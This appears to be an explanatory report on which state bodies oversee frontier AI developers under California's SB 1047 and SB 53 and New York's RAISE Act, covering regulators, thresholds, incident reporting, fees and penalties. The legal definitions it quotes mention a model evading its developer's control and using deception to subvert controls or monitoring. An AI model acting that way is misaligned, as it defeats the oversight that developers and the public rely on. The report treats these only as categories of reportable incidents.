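# Who oversees frontier AI in California and New York: the Board of Frontier Models, the Office of Emergency Services and New York's DIGIT office

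## What the state has to do under a frontier AI law

Frontier AI laws impose safety and disclosure duties on the companies that build the most powerful general-purpose AI models. The legislatures of California and New York passed three such bills between 2024 and 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, in September 2024. A year later he signed a narrower successor, SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

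All three measures include a duty to notify the state when something goes badly wrong with a model, but they send the notice to different offices. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have sent it to the Attorney General's staff. SB 53 sends it to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), the state's disaster agency. In New York it goes to a new office inside the Department of Financial Services (DFS), which supervises banks and insurers. According to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*, Governor Kathy Hochul announced that office in her State of the State address as the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT). The law firm Davis Polk, writing after Hochul signed the final text in March 2026, found no federal standard for reporting such incidents.

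The incident reports the state receives can be very short. Both states' forms must cover the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it arose from the company's internal use of the model. Both states exempt these reports from their public records laws, so journalists and researchers cannot request them.

SB 53 lets Cal OES pass a report to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies, but gives it no power to order a remedy, demand further documents or impose a fine. The New York office may pass a report to "other governmental entities", a phrase broad enough to include other states. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states share reports through a platform that financial regulators already have.

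### Six jobs

A frontier AI law creates up to six jobs for the state: receiving incident reports, reviewing them, keeping the law's definitions up to date, writing binding rules, suing violators and advising the legislature. None of the three measures gives all of these jobs to a single agency.

Receiving reports mostly requires secure administration. The office needs one channel for developers, another for the public, and a confidential one for the largest companies' summaries of the risks from using their models internally, which they normally send every three months. Reviewing reports is harder because the reviewer has to judge a technical claim by the company that knows the model best. Officials in both states must review what developers send and may choose whether to review what the public sends.

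When an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to alert a suitable authority, such as the police or a public safety agency. Neither Cal OES nor DIGIT is the first responder. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, explains that law enforcement can respond faster than Cal OES in such cases. The ordinary report is due later, within 15 days of discovery in California and within 72 hours in New York. These reports mainly build a record from which the state can learn.

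The definitions have to be kept up to date because all three measures define the models they cover partly by the amount of computing used in training. According to the committee's analysis, as training becomes more efficient, a developer may need less computing to produce a model capable of catastrophic harm. Someone therefore has to revisit the computing threshold. This is a form of rulemaking if that person can change the threshold, and a form of advice if he or she can only recommend a change, in which case the old threshold stands until legislators vote.

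Each state can sue a company that breaks its law. Each also advises its legislature through yearly anonymised reports, which Cal OES must begin in 2027 and the New York office in 2028. Because individual incident reports stay confidential, these yearly reports will be the main way legislators learn how often incidents occur.

### Where power and money come from

A state agency can regulate AI companies only within the powers a statute gives it, and a court can strike down a regulation that goes beyond them. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lets Cal OES write regulations only to name federal laws or guidance that developers may follow instead of the state's own reporting duty, and these must be at least as strict as that duty. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which rewrote the RAISE Act, contains the same clause and a much broader one, which lets the DIGIT office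 adopt rules to implement the whole act "as needed" and consider additional reporting requirements.

Rulemaking is the process by which an agency writes regulations that bind companies much as a statute does. Usually the agency publishes a draft, gives companies and the public a period to send written comments, considers them, and then adopts a final text. This procedure is called notice and comment. Agencies can also issue guidance, which tells companies what the agency considers good practice and normally does not bind them. Rulemaking is attractive because an agency can revise a regulation without waiting for a legislative majority. Companies tend to resist it for the same reason, since they cannot know today what the agency will require of them in three years. An earlier version of SB 53 let the Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers the law covered. Legislators removed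 that power, and the committee's analysis lists the removal among the changes they made to meet opponents' concerns.

State agencies usually get their money through an appropriation, a sum the legislature grants from the state budget. A law can create a duty without funding it, or suspend the duty until the funds arrive. SB 53 does the latter for CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster, whose section becomes operative "only upon an appropriation". The act sets no such condition on Cal OES's duties, but it doesn't appropriate money for them either.

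The other route is to charge the companies. A fee usually pays for a particular service, such as processing a filing, while an assessment divides a regulator's running costs among the firms it regulates. New York chose assessments. DFS will charge large developers "pro rata shares" of the cost of administering the act, but the legislature did not specify whether those shares depend on revenue, number of models or some other measure. With assessments, the office does not have to compete for budget money each year, but the state must know which companies to charge. New York's disclosure statement serves partly to provide this information. In it, a large developer identifies itself, its owners and its contact people, and it must renew the statement at least every two years.

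### A board, an office and an attorney general

A board of appointed members decides collectively. Several authorities can share the appointments so that no single politician controls the board, and the legislature can reserve seats for particular kinds of knowledge, as SB 1047 did for an expert in chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. But a board is slow, because it needs enough filled seats to act and its members must agree before it can approve a rule.

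In an office under one head, staff act on the director's instructions. The director can decide immediately what a board would put on next month's agenda. The chain of responsibility is also short, since the New York office reports to the Superintendent of Financial Services, whom the governor appoints. The office's expertise depends on whom it can hire, and how actively it works depends on how much the governor at the time cares about its mission.

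Voters elect the attorney general in both California and New York, so neither answers to the governor. Each enforces the law by suing after a violation, and the suit succeeds only if a court agrees. Only California's Attorney General can seek the penalties in SB 53, which reach $1 million per violation. New York's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The office in DFS can also charge a company $1,000 for each day without a proper disclosure statement, after notice and a hearing. These sums are modest for the companies concerned, because the penalties apply only to groups with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, and $1 million is less than 0.2 per cent of such a group's revenue.

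### Which developers the laws cover

SB 53 and the RAISE Act use the same thresholds. Both define a *foundation model* as an AI model that is trained on broad data, produces general-purpose output and can adapt to a wide range of tasks. A foundation model is a *frontier model* if its training took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, the elementary calculations that computer chips perform. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. A set of linked machines capable of 10^20 operations per second, the minimum for a computing cluster under SB 1047, would need 10^6 seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to reach the threshold at its theoretical maximum speed.

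A *frontier developer* is a person or company that has trained or begun training such a model and has itself used, or intends to use, that much computing. A small firm that lightly adapts someone else's frontier model therefore falls outside the definition. SB 1047, by contrast, would have covered a model above 10^26 operations only if the computing cost more than $100 million, and it had a separate threshold for fine-tuning, at 3 × 10^25 operations and $10 million.

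A company can estimate the number of operations before training starts, and outsiders have some chance of checking it, but it may not track how dangerous a model is. In his veto message on SB 1047, Newsom objected that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the largest ones, or more so. The expert group he then convened, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, recommended that policymakers be able to change the metric itself as well as the number. It pointed to the European Union's AI Act, which has a default threshold of 10^25 operations, a tenth of the state laws' threshold, and lets the regulator weigh other evidence, such as a model's number of users.

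The second threshold is revenue. A *large frontier developer* is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue from all sources above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Every frontier developer must publish a basic report on each new model and notify the state of critical safety incidents. Only a large one must also publish a *frontier AI framework*, a document setting out how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and send summaries of its internal risk assessments to the state.

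The same threshold applies to penalties. In both states, the penalty clauses for failing to report an incident cover only large frontier developers. A company with a frontier model and $400 million in revenue therefore has a legal duty to report but faces no civil penalty under either clause if it doesn't.

### Catastrophic risk and the four incidents

Both laws define *catastrophic risk* as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have done one of three things:

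- given expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

Legislators excluded harm from information that is publicly accessible elsewhere in similar form, from lawful federal government activity, and from a combination of software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

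The definition of a *critical safety incident* builds on this one. It has four branches, identical in the two states.

| Critical safety incident | Harm that must have occurred |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to, modification of or removal of a frontier model's weights (the numerical parameters that training adjusts) | Death or bodily injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | Harm to people or property; on the natural reading, on the scale of the catastrophic-risk definition |
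| Loss of control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury |
| A model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this | None, but the conduct must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk |

The first and third branches leave a wide gap. If a foreign intelligence service copies a frontier model's weights and nobody has yet been harmed, the theft is not a critical safety incident in either state, even though the developer cannot recall the copy. Likewise, a model that escapes its developer's control and damages another company's computers qualifies under the third branch only if someone dies or is injured. SB 1047 would have covered many such cases, because it required a report of any listed event, including theft of weights, that "demonstrably increases the risk" of a critical harm. An earlier version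 of SB 53 was also broader, and according to the committee's analysis, legislators narrowed some categories to incidents that actually result in harm.

SB 53 has a second, broader definition of "critical safety incident" in its whistleblower protections, which the RAISE Act lacks. In this definition, the part on model weights also covers property damage, and all four parts apply to foundation models in general. The protections cover employees responsible for managing the risk of these incidents, so an engineer's job can include watching for a theft of weights that the company has no duty to report.

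The fourth branch is the only one under which a company can warn the state before anyone is hurt, and its reports are the hardest to write and to assess. The company has to decide that a model's behaviour was deceptive, that no test had prompted it, and that it points to materially greater catastrophic risk. An official who wants to question that judgement needs to understand how developers monitor their models.

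### The three measures

SB 53 took effect about three months after it was signed, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). New York took longer because Hochul signed the RAISE Act on condition that legislators pass a chapter amendment, the state's term for a follow-up law agreed with the governor. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* gives the dates she signed the act and the amendment.

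| Measure | Dates | State bodies |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California) | Passed 28–29 August 2024; vetoed September 2024 | Board of Frontier Models, within the Government Operations Agency (GovOps), to approve that agency's rules; Attorney General to receive incident reports and sue |
| SB 53 (California) | Signed 29 September 2025; in force 1 January 2026 | Cal OES to receive incident reports; Department of Technology to advise on definitions; Attorney General to sue |
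| RAISE Act (New York) | Passed June 2025; signed 19 December 2025; chapter amendment signed 27 March 2026; in force from 1 January 2027 | DIGIT, within DFS, to receive incident reports and write rules; Attorney General to sue |

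## SB 1047's proposed regulator, February to September 2024

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024. According to the dates in BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047* (2024), legislators amended it ten times before the final votes at the end of August, and several amendments restructured the proposed regulator. In March the bill put a Frontier Model Division in the state's technology department and required some developers to follow its guidance. By July the bill had placed a Board of Frontier Models above the Division. The final text dropped the Division but kept the Board, and had GovOps write the rules, subject to the Board's approval.

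### The Frontier Model Division

The Division would have been part of the California Department of Technology, which belongs to GovOps and answers to the state's chief information officer. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), an analysis of the March version for legislators, the director's existing duties concern the government's own computer systems, such as setting technology standards for state agencies and cutting duplicate spending. Supervising private AI developers would have been new to the department.

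Developers would have dealt with the Division mainly through certificates. Before using more than 10^26 operations to train a model, a developer would have had to decide whether it could make a *positive safety determination*. This meant it could reasonably rule out that the model had, or came close to having, a *hazardous capability*, after leaving a margin for safety and for changes after training. A model had a hazardous capability if it could help someone cause a very large harm that would be significantly more difficult to cause without it, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

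A developer that made this finding had to certify it to the Division under penalty of perjury and give its reasons. A developer that could not make the finding could still train the model if no unreasonable risk of such a harm remained. Before training, it had to put safeguards in place, including cybersecurity protections, the ability to shut the model down, and a written safety and security protocol, with a copy sent to the Division. After training, the developer had to test the model. If the tests supported the finding, it had to send the Division a certificate with its methods and results. Otherwise, a senior officer had to certify every year that the company was following the safeguards.

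The Division would have reviewed the yearly certificates and advised the Attorney General on possible violations. It could not have sued, and developers would not have needed its permission to train or release a model. In *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on 18 June, staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection stressed that the bill created no state licensing regime.

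The Division's strongest power was its guidance. Under the March version, a developer without a positive safety determination would have had to implement all "covered guidance", which included the Division's own guidance and material from the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), standards bodies and industry practice. The Division could therefore have changed these developers' obligations by publishing guidance, without adopting a regulation.

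A coalition of trade associations led by the California Chamber of Commerce objected that nobody could yet tell what would count as an industry best practice or a standards body. Wiener replied that he had deliberately left the definition open because the field was still changing and no one could list the right guidance in advance. The Senate Judiciary Committee partly agreed with the critics and called the language arguably too vague. When the bill reached the Assembly, it still required developers to implement covered guidance, and it also required each safety protocol to meet any further criteria that the Division stated. The Assembly committee removed both requirements in June, so developers only had to "consider" the Division's guidance. The Division thus lost its main power over companies two months before legislators abolished it.

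It would also have published anonymised incident reports and accredited outside auditors. Under the March version, it would have run confidential forums where developers could compare safety practices without breaking antitrust law. It would have drafted model jury instructions for lawsuits over harm from AI models, and the state's Judicial Council could have adopted or ignored them. By the summer, its proposed duties included describing which AI incidents would probably amount to a state of emergency, and what the Governor could then order.

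### Fees and costs

The 3 July 2024 version of SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), would have required the Division to charge companies fees, including one for submitting a certificate. The fees had to cover, but not exceed, the reasonable cost of the Division's work. They would have gone into a new Frontier Model Division Programs Fund, which the Division could spend only after the Legislature appropriated the money.

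The Division would also have collected no certificate fees until a model met the threshold, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described in June 2024 as roughly ten times the computing power behind any model then in existence. It would probably have needed other public money to hire its first staff, who would have had guidance to write and regulations to prepare.

The Legislature's lawyers labelled the July text "Appropriation: NO" and "Fiscal Committee: YES", meaning that the bill granted no money but would have cost the state enough to need a hearing before the appropriations committees. Staff of the Senate appropriations committee analysed it twice in May. In June, the Assembly privacy committee proposed adding a Board but gave no cost figure.

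In January 2026 the Legislative Analyst's Office (2026), the Legislature's nonpartisan fiscal adviser, assessed a proposed ballot measure that would create a commission to oversee certain frontier AI companies. It expected the commission to cost the state tens of millions of dollars a year, which fees, assessments and penalties would generally cover. The commission's design differs from that of SB 1047's Division, so the estimate indicates only what a standalone regulator in this field might cost.

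### A board above the Division

The June amendments gave the Division two larger tasks. From 2027 it would write regulations updating the computing thresholds that determined which models the bill covered. It would also accredit the auditors whose certificate a developer would need, from 2028, before using or releasing a covered model. The committee saw a danger in letting one office decide both which companies the law covered and how strictly it applied to them. It therefore placed a Board of Frontier Models over the Division "to supervise and direct" it, and moved the Division from the Department of Technology to GovOps.

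This first Board had five members. The Governor would appoint one each from the open-source community, the AI industry and academia, subject to Senate confirmation. The Speaker of the Assembly and the Senate Rules Committee would each appoint one more, with no required background. The committee hoped that this mix would keep the Division's work fair and unbiased. Two of the three reserved seats went to groups with a stake in how strict the Division would be, and no seat required knowledge of weapons, cybersecurity or AI safety. The Division was to have the expertise, and the Board was to oversee the Division.

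The committee wanted the thresholds to be adjustable up or down. A smaller model might one day be able to cause a critical harm, the bill's term for the mass-casualty or $500 million harms it aimed to prevent. But models at 10^26 might turn out to be harmless, and a fixed threshold would then leave the Division with too much paperwork about them.

The threshold for fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on new data, worried the committee more. The bill made the original developer responsible for a modified copy until someone else had added 3 × 10^25 operations, almost a third of the computing used to train a model at the main threshold. According to leaked figures, which the committee treated as only roughly right, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes. OpenAI reported that a model's behaviour begins to change after fine-tuning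 on 50 to 100 examples, or about 200,000 tokens, which is roughly one part in 65 million of GPT-4's training text. The committee doubted that any developer could vouch for its model, as the bill would have required, against changes millions of times larger than those already known to alter behaviour.

The Division's regulations had to reflect technological developments, scientific literature and accepted standards, and identify the models with the greatest risk of enabling critical harm. The Division could not change the requirement that training cost more than $100 million. If it did not issue the regulations by 1 January 2027, the original thresholds would remain in force.

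By 3 July, legislators had already dropped the accreditation of auditors and the requirement for a certificate before release. Developers would instead hire an auditor every year from 2028, and the Division would publish guidance on how to conduct the audit. The July text also allowed Division employees to report violations by the Division to the State Auditor.

### The argument over a specialist regulator

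SB 1047's sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. In the letters that committee staff quoted, they argued mostly for safeguards in general. The committees and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk and supported the bill, made more of the case for an expert public body.

The March version recommended audits without requiring them, and the institute objected that large technology companies "should not be grading their own homework". It wanted the Division either to audit developers itself or to certify independent auditors to do so. The Senate Judiciary Committee took up the point and suggested a stronger role for the Division and the Attorney General. It added that oversight of such complex technology might also depend on building up the Division's resources. Its staff also quoted Paul Scharre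 of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, who argued that waiting for concrete harm would almost certainly mean regulating too late.

The trade associations argued that California should wait to consider safety protocols until the U.S. AI Safety Institute, then a new body within NIST, had finished developing standards. Wiener replied that joint action by Congress and the White House was in doubt. The associations also predicted that a threshold based on computing power would be obsolete within a year. That is a good argument against a fixed threshold, but it also supports giving someone the power to change the threshold, as the June amendments did.

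The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, called the harms in the bill imaginary and predicted that the rules would entrench the largest companies. The Judiciary Committee replied to the first charge by pointing out that leading researchers and the heads of the main AI companies had signed a statement about the risk of extinction from AI.

Anthropic (2024), a San Francisco company that develops frontier models, opposed the Division in a letter to the Assembly Appropriations Committee on 23 July. It agreed that private companies lacked adequate incentives to manage catastrophic risk and that regulation should supply them, but it objected to officials deciding in advance what a good safety plan contains. The company's leaders had spent months writing its own plan, and they found many ambiguities the first time they applied it to a product. Anthropic argued that a state agency would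 have a "broad yet vague" mandate and that its staff would lack firsthand experience of developing such models. It saw a substantial risk that the agency would be wrong about which measures work. It also reported a fear among stakeholders that the Division's opinions or political agenda could harm startups and independent developers.

Anthropic proposed deterrence in place of supervision. Each developer would decide what went into its safety plan and publish it. The state would act before any harm only if a company had no plan, failed to follow it, lied about it or created an imminent catastrophic risk. If a catastrophe occurred, a court would weigh the quality of the plan in deciding whether the company was liable. The Division would have no remaining duties, and GovOps could raise the threshold for covered models, after notice and comment, as evidence accumulated.

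The point about experience is strongest against the Division as it would have been in its first year. The Division could have used its fee to hire people who had built models, though it would have had to compete with AI companies' salaries. The July text also reduced the risk of an arbitrary regulator, because developers only had to consider the guidance and the threshold regulations had to follow published evidence. Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome, since it was one of the few companies the Division would have supervised.

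Deterrence also has a problem with expertise. Under Anthropic's proposal, a judge or jury would decide after a disaster whether a company's safety plan fell short of best practice, and they would have less technical knowledge than a specialist agency could build up. The Division's model jury instructions were meant to help by telling jurors how to compare a developer's protocol with those of similar companies.

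The disagreement is therefore about when the state should judge a safety plan. Judging a plan before anyone is hurt requires officials who can read it critically, and a dedicated office is the obvious place to employ them. A permanent staff of experts is hard to justify if the state should wait for harm. In its letter, Anthropic treated the new agency as a consequence of enforcement before harm and proposed removing both.

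### The August amendments

The Assembly Appropriations Committee voted for the bill on 15 August, as SiliconANGLE's *California advances AI regulation bill amid Silicon Valley concerns* (2024) reported. The amended text, dated 19 August, removed the Frontier Model Division and the criminal penalties for perjury. Supporters of the change argued that it reduced accountability only slightly, because the Attorney General had always been the enforcer.

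Some of the Division's tasks moved elsewhere and some disappeared. The table compares the July text with the version that legislators finally passed.

| Task | July 2024 text | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Updating the computing thresholds by regulation | Division, supervised by the Board | GovOps, with the Board's approval |
| Guidance on preventing critical harm | Division | GovOps, with the Board's approval |
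| Standards for outside audits | Division, as guidance | GovOps, as binding regulations, with the Board's approval |
| Receiving yearly compliance filings | Division | Attorney General |
| Receiving incident reports within 72 hours | Division | Attorney General |
| Publishing summaries of the filings and anonymised incident reports | Division | Nobody |
| Advising on AI-related states of emergency | Division and an advisory committee | Nobody |
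| Drafting model jury instructions | Division | Nobody |
| Charging fees | Division | Nobody |

The final bill dropped the Division, as Anthropic had asked, but gave GovOps a larger role than Anthropic had proposed. Anthropic had suggested letting GovOps raise the threshold. The bill required GovOps to update both thresholds every year, which allowed it to lower them too, and made it responsible for the audit rules and safety guidance. The change also increased the state's formal power over audits, because GovOps could bind auditors, whom the Division could only have advised. Audits would start in 2026 instead of 2028.

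In a second letter, on 21 August, Anthropic (2024) told Governor Newsom that the amended bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs, although it was not certain. One of its remaining worries was the audit power. GovOps's guidance on safety plans would not bind developers, but its regulations would shape the audits that every developer had to undergo. Auditors would check compliance with the whole bill, including its open-ended duty to take "reasonable care". Although companies could ignore auditors' recommendations, Anthropic worried that auditors could pass on the state's view of a good safety plan to developers before any harm had occurred. It thought this would probably not happen, and that good implementation could produce clear standards and a working market for audits.

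### The nine-member Board

In the bill it passed, the California Legislature enlarged the Board from five members to nine, who would take office from 1 January 2026. The new seats added the technical knowledge that the June version had left to the Division.

| Seats | Required background | Who appoints |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Open-source community | Governor, with Senate confirmation |
| 1 | AI industry | Governor, with Senate confirmation |
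| 1 | Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Governor, with Senate confirmation |
| 1 | AI safety | Governor, with Senate confirmation |
| 1 | Cybersecurity of critical infrastructure | Governor, with Senate confirmation |
| 2 | Academics with expertise in AI | Speaker of the Assembly |
| 2 | None specified | Senate Rules Committee |

The weapons and cybersecurity seats match harms in the bill's definition of critical harm, so at least one member would have understood each of those threats in detail. Unlike the June version, this Board had no Division beneath it, so its nine members would have had to supply the expertise themselves and to read and judge whatever GovOps drafted. The bill let the Governor appoint an executive officer as the Board's administrative head, again with Senate confirmation, but it did not provide for technical staff.

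The Board would sit within GovOps and be independent of the Department of Technology, where the Division had started. It would not be independent of the Governor, who would choose five of its nine members and its executive officer. GovOps, which would write the rules, is also part of the Governor's cabinet. A governor who wanted weak or strict rules could have had allies both in the agency writing them and on the Board approving them.

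The bill required members to be free of outside influence and to take instructions from no one. But each member served at the pleasure of whoever had appointed them, for up to eight consecutive years, so an appointing authority could dismiss a member over a vote without giving a reason. Regulators meant to be independent often have fixed terms to prevent this.

The bill also would have barred members from holding a financial interest in an entity that the Board regulated. An engineer with shares in a company that trained covered models would have had to give them up to take the industry seat, so the likely candidates were people from smaller firms or from companies that used AI without training the largest models. The rule would have kept the largest developers from voting on their own obligations, but it would also have excluded many of the people who knew the most recent models best.

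### What GovOps had to write and the Board had to approve

The bill would have required GovOps to produce three documents by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. One was a regulation setting the computing thresholds for new models and for fine-tuned ones. In writing it, GovOps would have had to consider how much computing had gone into models that were reasonably likely to cause a critical harm, any similar thresholds in federal law, and the views of academics, industry, the open-source community and other government bodies.

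The audit regulation had to ensure the integrity, independence, efficiency and effectiveness of audits. It applied to auditors as well as developers, and the Attorney General could seek civil penalties from an auditor who intentionally or recklessly broke it. The remaining document was guidance on preventing unreasonable risks, which could explain developers' duties in more detail. Developers had to consider it alongside industry best practice and federal guidance. Both the regulation and the guidance had to be at least consistent with what the U.S. AI Safety Institute and NIST had issued, which partly addressed the trade associations' complaint about conflicting rules.

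Nothing in these documents would have taken effect without the Board's approval. The bill did not let the Board draft rules or order GovOps to write them, and it set no voting rule or deadline for the Board's decisions. The Board's influence would have come from the threat of refusal, so GovOps would have had good reason to consult members early.

If the Board had rejected the first threshold regulation, the original figures of 10^26 and 3 × 10^25 operations would have stayed in force, even as they became outdated. If it had rejected the audit regulation, developers would still have had to hire auditors, because that duty began a year before the first regulation was due. The auditors would have had to follow "best practices for auditors", though few such practices existed.

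The timetable would have been tight even without a dispute. The Board would have existed for twelve months before the first deadline. In that year, the Governor and legislative leaders would have had to choose nine members, five of them subject to Senate confirmation. GovOps would have had to consult, draft two regulations and a set of guidance, and get them approved. After that, it would have had to issue new regulations every year.

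### What went to the Attorney General, and the money that remained

The Attorney General replaced the Division as the recipient of developers' filings. Developers would have sent that office redacted copies of their safety protocols and audit reports, and unredacted copies on request. They would also have filed a yearly statement of compliance, signed by the chief technology officer or someone more senior, with an assessment of the critical harms that the model might cause. Operators of large computing clusters would have had to give the Attorney General customer records on request. Employees could have reported concerns to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner.

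The bill also gave the Attorney General stronger remedies than either state's law does today. For a violation that caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety, a court could impose a penalty of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30 per cent for a later violation. For a model trained with $100 million of computing, the maximum penalties were $10 million and then $30 million. The Attorney General could also ask a court for an injunction against any violation, before any harm occurred. Anthropic called this power "a vector for overreach", although much narrower than in earlier versions.

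The final bill no longer required anyone to read the filings. The Division would have reviewed the certificates every year, published a summary of its findings and told the Attorney General about possible violations. Under the final text, the documents would have gone directly to the Attorney General's office, whose lawyers could choose whether to examine them. The Board's nine experts were best placed to spot a weak safety plan, but they would have seen only the public version of a developer's protocol and had no right to see incident reports. The Attorney General's office would have held the full protocol but would have had to find its own technical advice.

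The amendments removed all fees, along with the Division and the Frontier Model Division Programs Fund. Only the section on CalCompute, the public computing cluster, depended on an appropriation. The rest of the bill, including the Board and the yearly regulations, would have become law without funding, and GovOps would have had to absorb the cost or request money in the next budget. Penalties would have gone into an existing fund for public rights enforcement, so the Board would have received no money from successful lawsuits.

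### The veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he objected to which models the bill covered, citing the dangers of smaller, specialised models. That objection would apply equally whether the bill created a Division, a Board or no new body.

The regulator's main power bears on this objection, since GovOps and the Board could have changed the computing thresholds every year. But the bill itself fixed the minimum training costs and adjusted them only for inflation. A small biology model trained from scratch for $5 million would have stayed outside the law however low the Board had agreed to set the computing threshold. The Assembly privacy committee had observed in June that the $100 million figure might one day need to change and that only the Legislature could change it.

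## SB 53 gives the work to existing offices, October 2024 to September 2025

On the day he vetoed SB 1047, Governor Newsom announced that he had convened experts to help California develop "workable guardrails" for AI. A year later he signed SB 53, which divided the state's work among Cal OES, the Attorney General, the Department of Technology and GovOps instead of creating a new regulator. None of these offices can write safety rules for developers, and only legislators can change which companies the law covers.

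### The working group's report

The Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models published the final version of its *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. The group's leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley. According to a law firm's summary, Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025), the group wanted policymakers to prioritize transparency towards the public, including about developers' cybersecurity and pre-release assessments of their models.

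The group recommended a hybrid system for reporting incidents, mandatory for developers and voluntary for users of their models. It compared this with fields where governments already collect reports of medical complications, equipment malfunctions and near misses. Aggregating such reports narrows the gap between what a government knows and what companies know. It also helps the government work with companies on fixes and judge later whether a regulation is worth its cost.

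Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted these passages at length when they analysed SB 53. In them the group referred to "the government" and "regulators" but named no agency. Legislators first chose the Attorney General to receive the reports, then switched to Cal OES in early September 2025. The group's reasoning offers a way to compare the two offices, because a recipient can do what the group described only if its staff understand the reports and can discuss them with developers.

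The group also argued that disclosure is not enough, because developers do not fully understand their own models' risks. It wanted outside evaluators, who are more numerous and varied than a company's own testers and have no commercial tie to the company. It suggested that states could use the technical infrastructure and expertise of federal AI institutions for standardised risk evaluations. This would let a state check companies' claims without building its own technical agency, but the state would depend on federal cooperation.

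### Drafts that relied on the Attorney General

Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025, and the Senate approved an early version by 37 votes to 0. The 8 July text gave the Attorney General nearly all of the oversight. Developers would have reported critical safety incidents to that office, which would have reviewed the reports and could have sued violators. The Attorney General could also have adopted a regulation to redefine which developers the bill covered, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. The privacy committee's staff presented this power as the replacement for SB 1047's Board of Frontier Models.

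The July draft would have given the Attorney General more freedom than the Board, which could not have changed the $100 million minimum training cost. The Attorney General could have added criteria based on a model's capabilities or a company's resources. Staff's reasons for this flexibility were that training was becoming more efficient and that computing power might not remain the best proxy for catastrophic risk.

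The draft also required the definition to apply to "well-resourced large developers at the frontier" of AI. If the Attorney General found that smaller companies, or companies well behind the frontier, might create substantial catastrophic risk, the office could not itself bring them under the law but had to send the Legislature a proposal promptly. If the office adopted no regulation by the deadline, the original definition, based on 10^26 operations, would stay in force.

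In a letter that appears in the California Legislature's analysis of the 2 September text, the Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, and several advocacy groups defended the Attorney General's power to define the covered companies. They argued that the draft followed the working group's advice to let thresholds adapt, and that the Attorney General would have to weigh the factors the group had proposed. They did not address a weakness in the draft, which let one elected official define the covered companies and then sue them. The privacy committee had tried to avoid such a concentration of power in 2024 by putting a board above the Frontier Model Division.

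At its hearing on 16 July, the committee questioned whether the Attorney General could respond quickly enough to an imminent threat. Wiener agreed to add the 24-hour alert for such cases, which is now in the act. He also agreed to require developers to tell the Attorney General when a model first crossed some of their own capability thresholds. This would have given the state a warning before any incident, but the requirement is not in the enacted law.

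Another July amendment limited the bill to developers with more than $100 million in yearly revenue, a figure Anthropic had recently used in its transparency proposal. Staff justified the limit by citing the working group's view that computing power alone was an imperfect measure. But the same group had called thresholds based on a developer's general characteristics "generally undesirable", because small companies, such as China's DeepSeek, can build influential and risky models. In September, after the revenue threshold had risen to $500 million, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations quoted that warning in opposing the bill.

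| Question | 8 July text | 17 July text | 5 September text, later enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives incident reports? | Attorney General | Attorney General | Cal OES |
| Who can change which developers the law covers? | Attorney General, by regulation | Attorney General, by regulation | Legislature, with advice from the Department of Technology |
| What happens to assessments of risk from internal use? | Developer publishes them | Developer publishes them | Developer sends confidential summaries to Cal OES |
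| Must developers hire outside auditors? | No | Yes, every year from 2030 | No |
| What is the revenue threshold? | None | $100 million | $500 million |
| What is the maximum civil penalty? | Unspecified | $10 million | $1 million |

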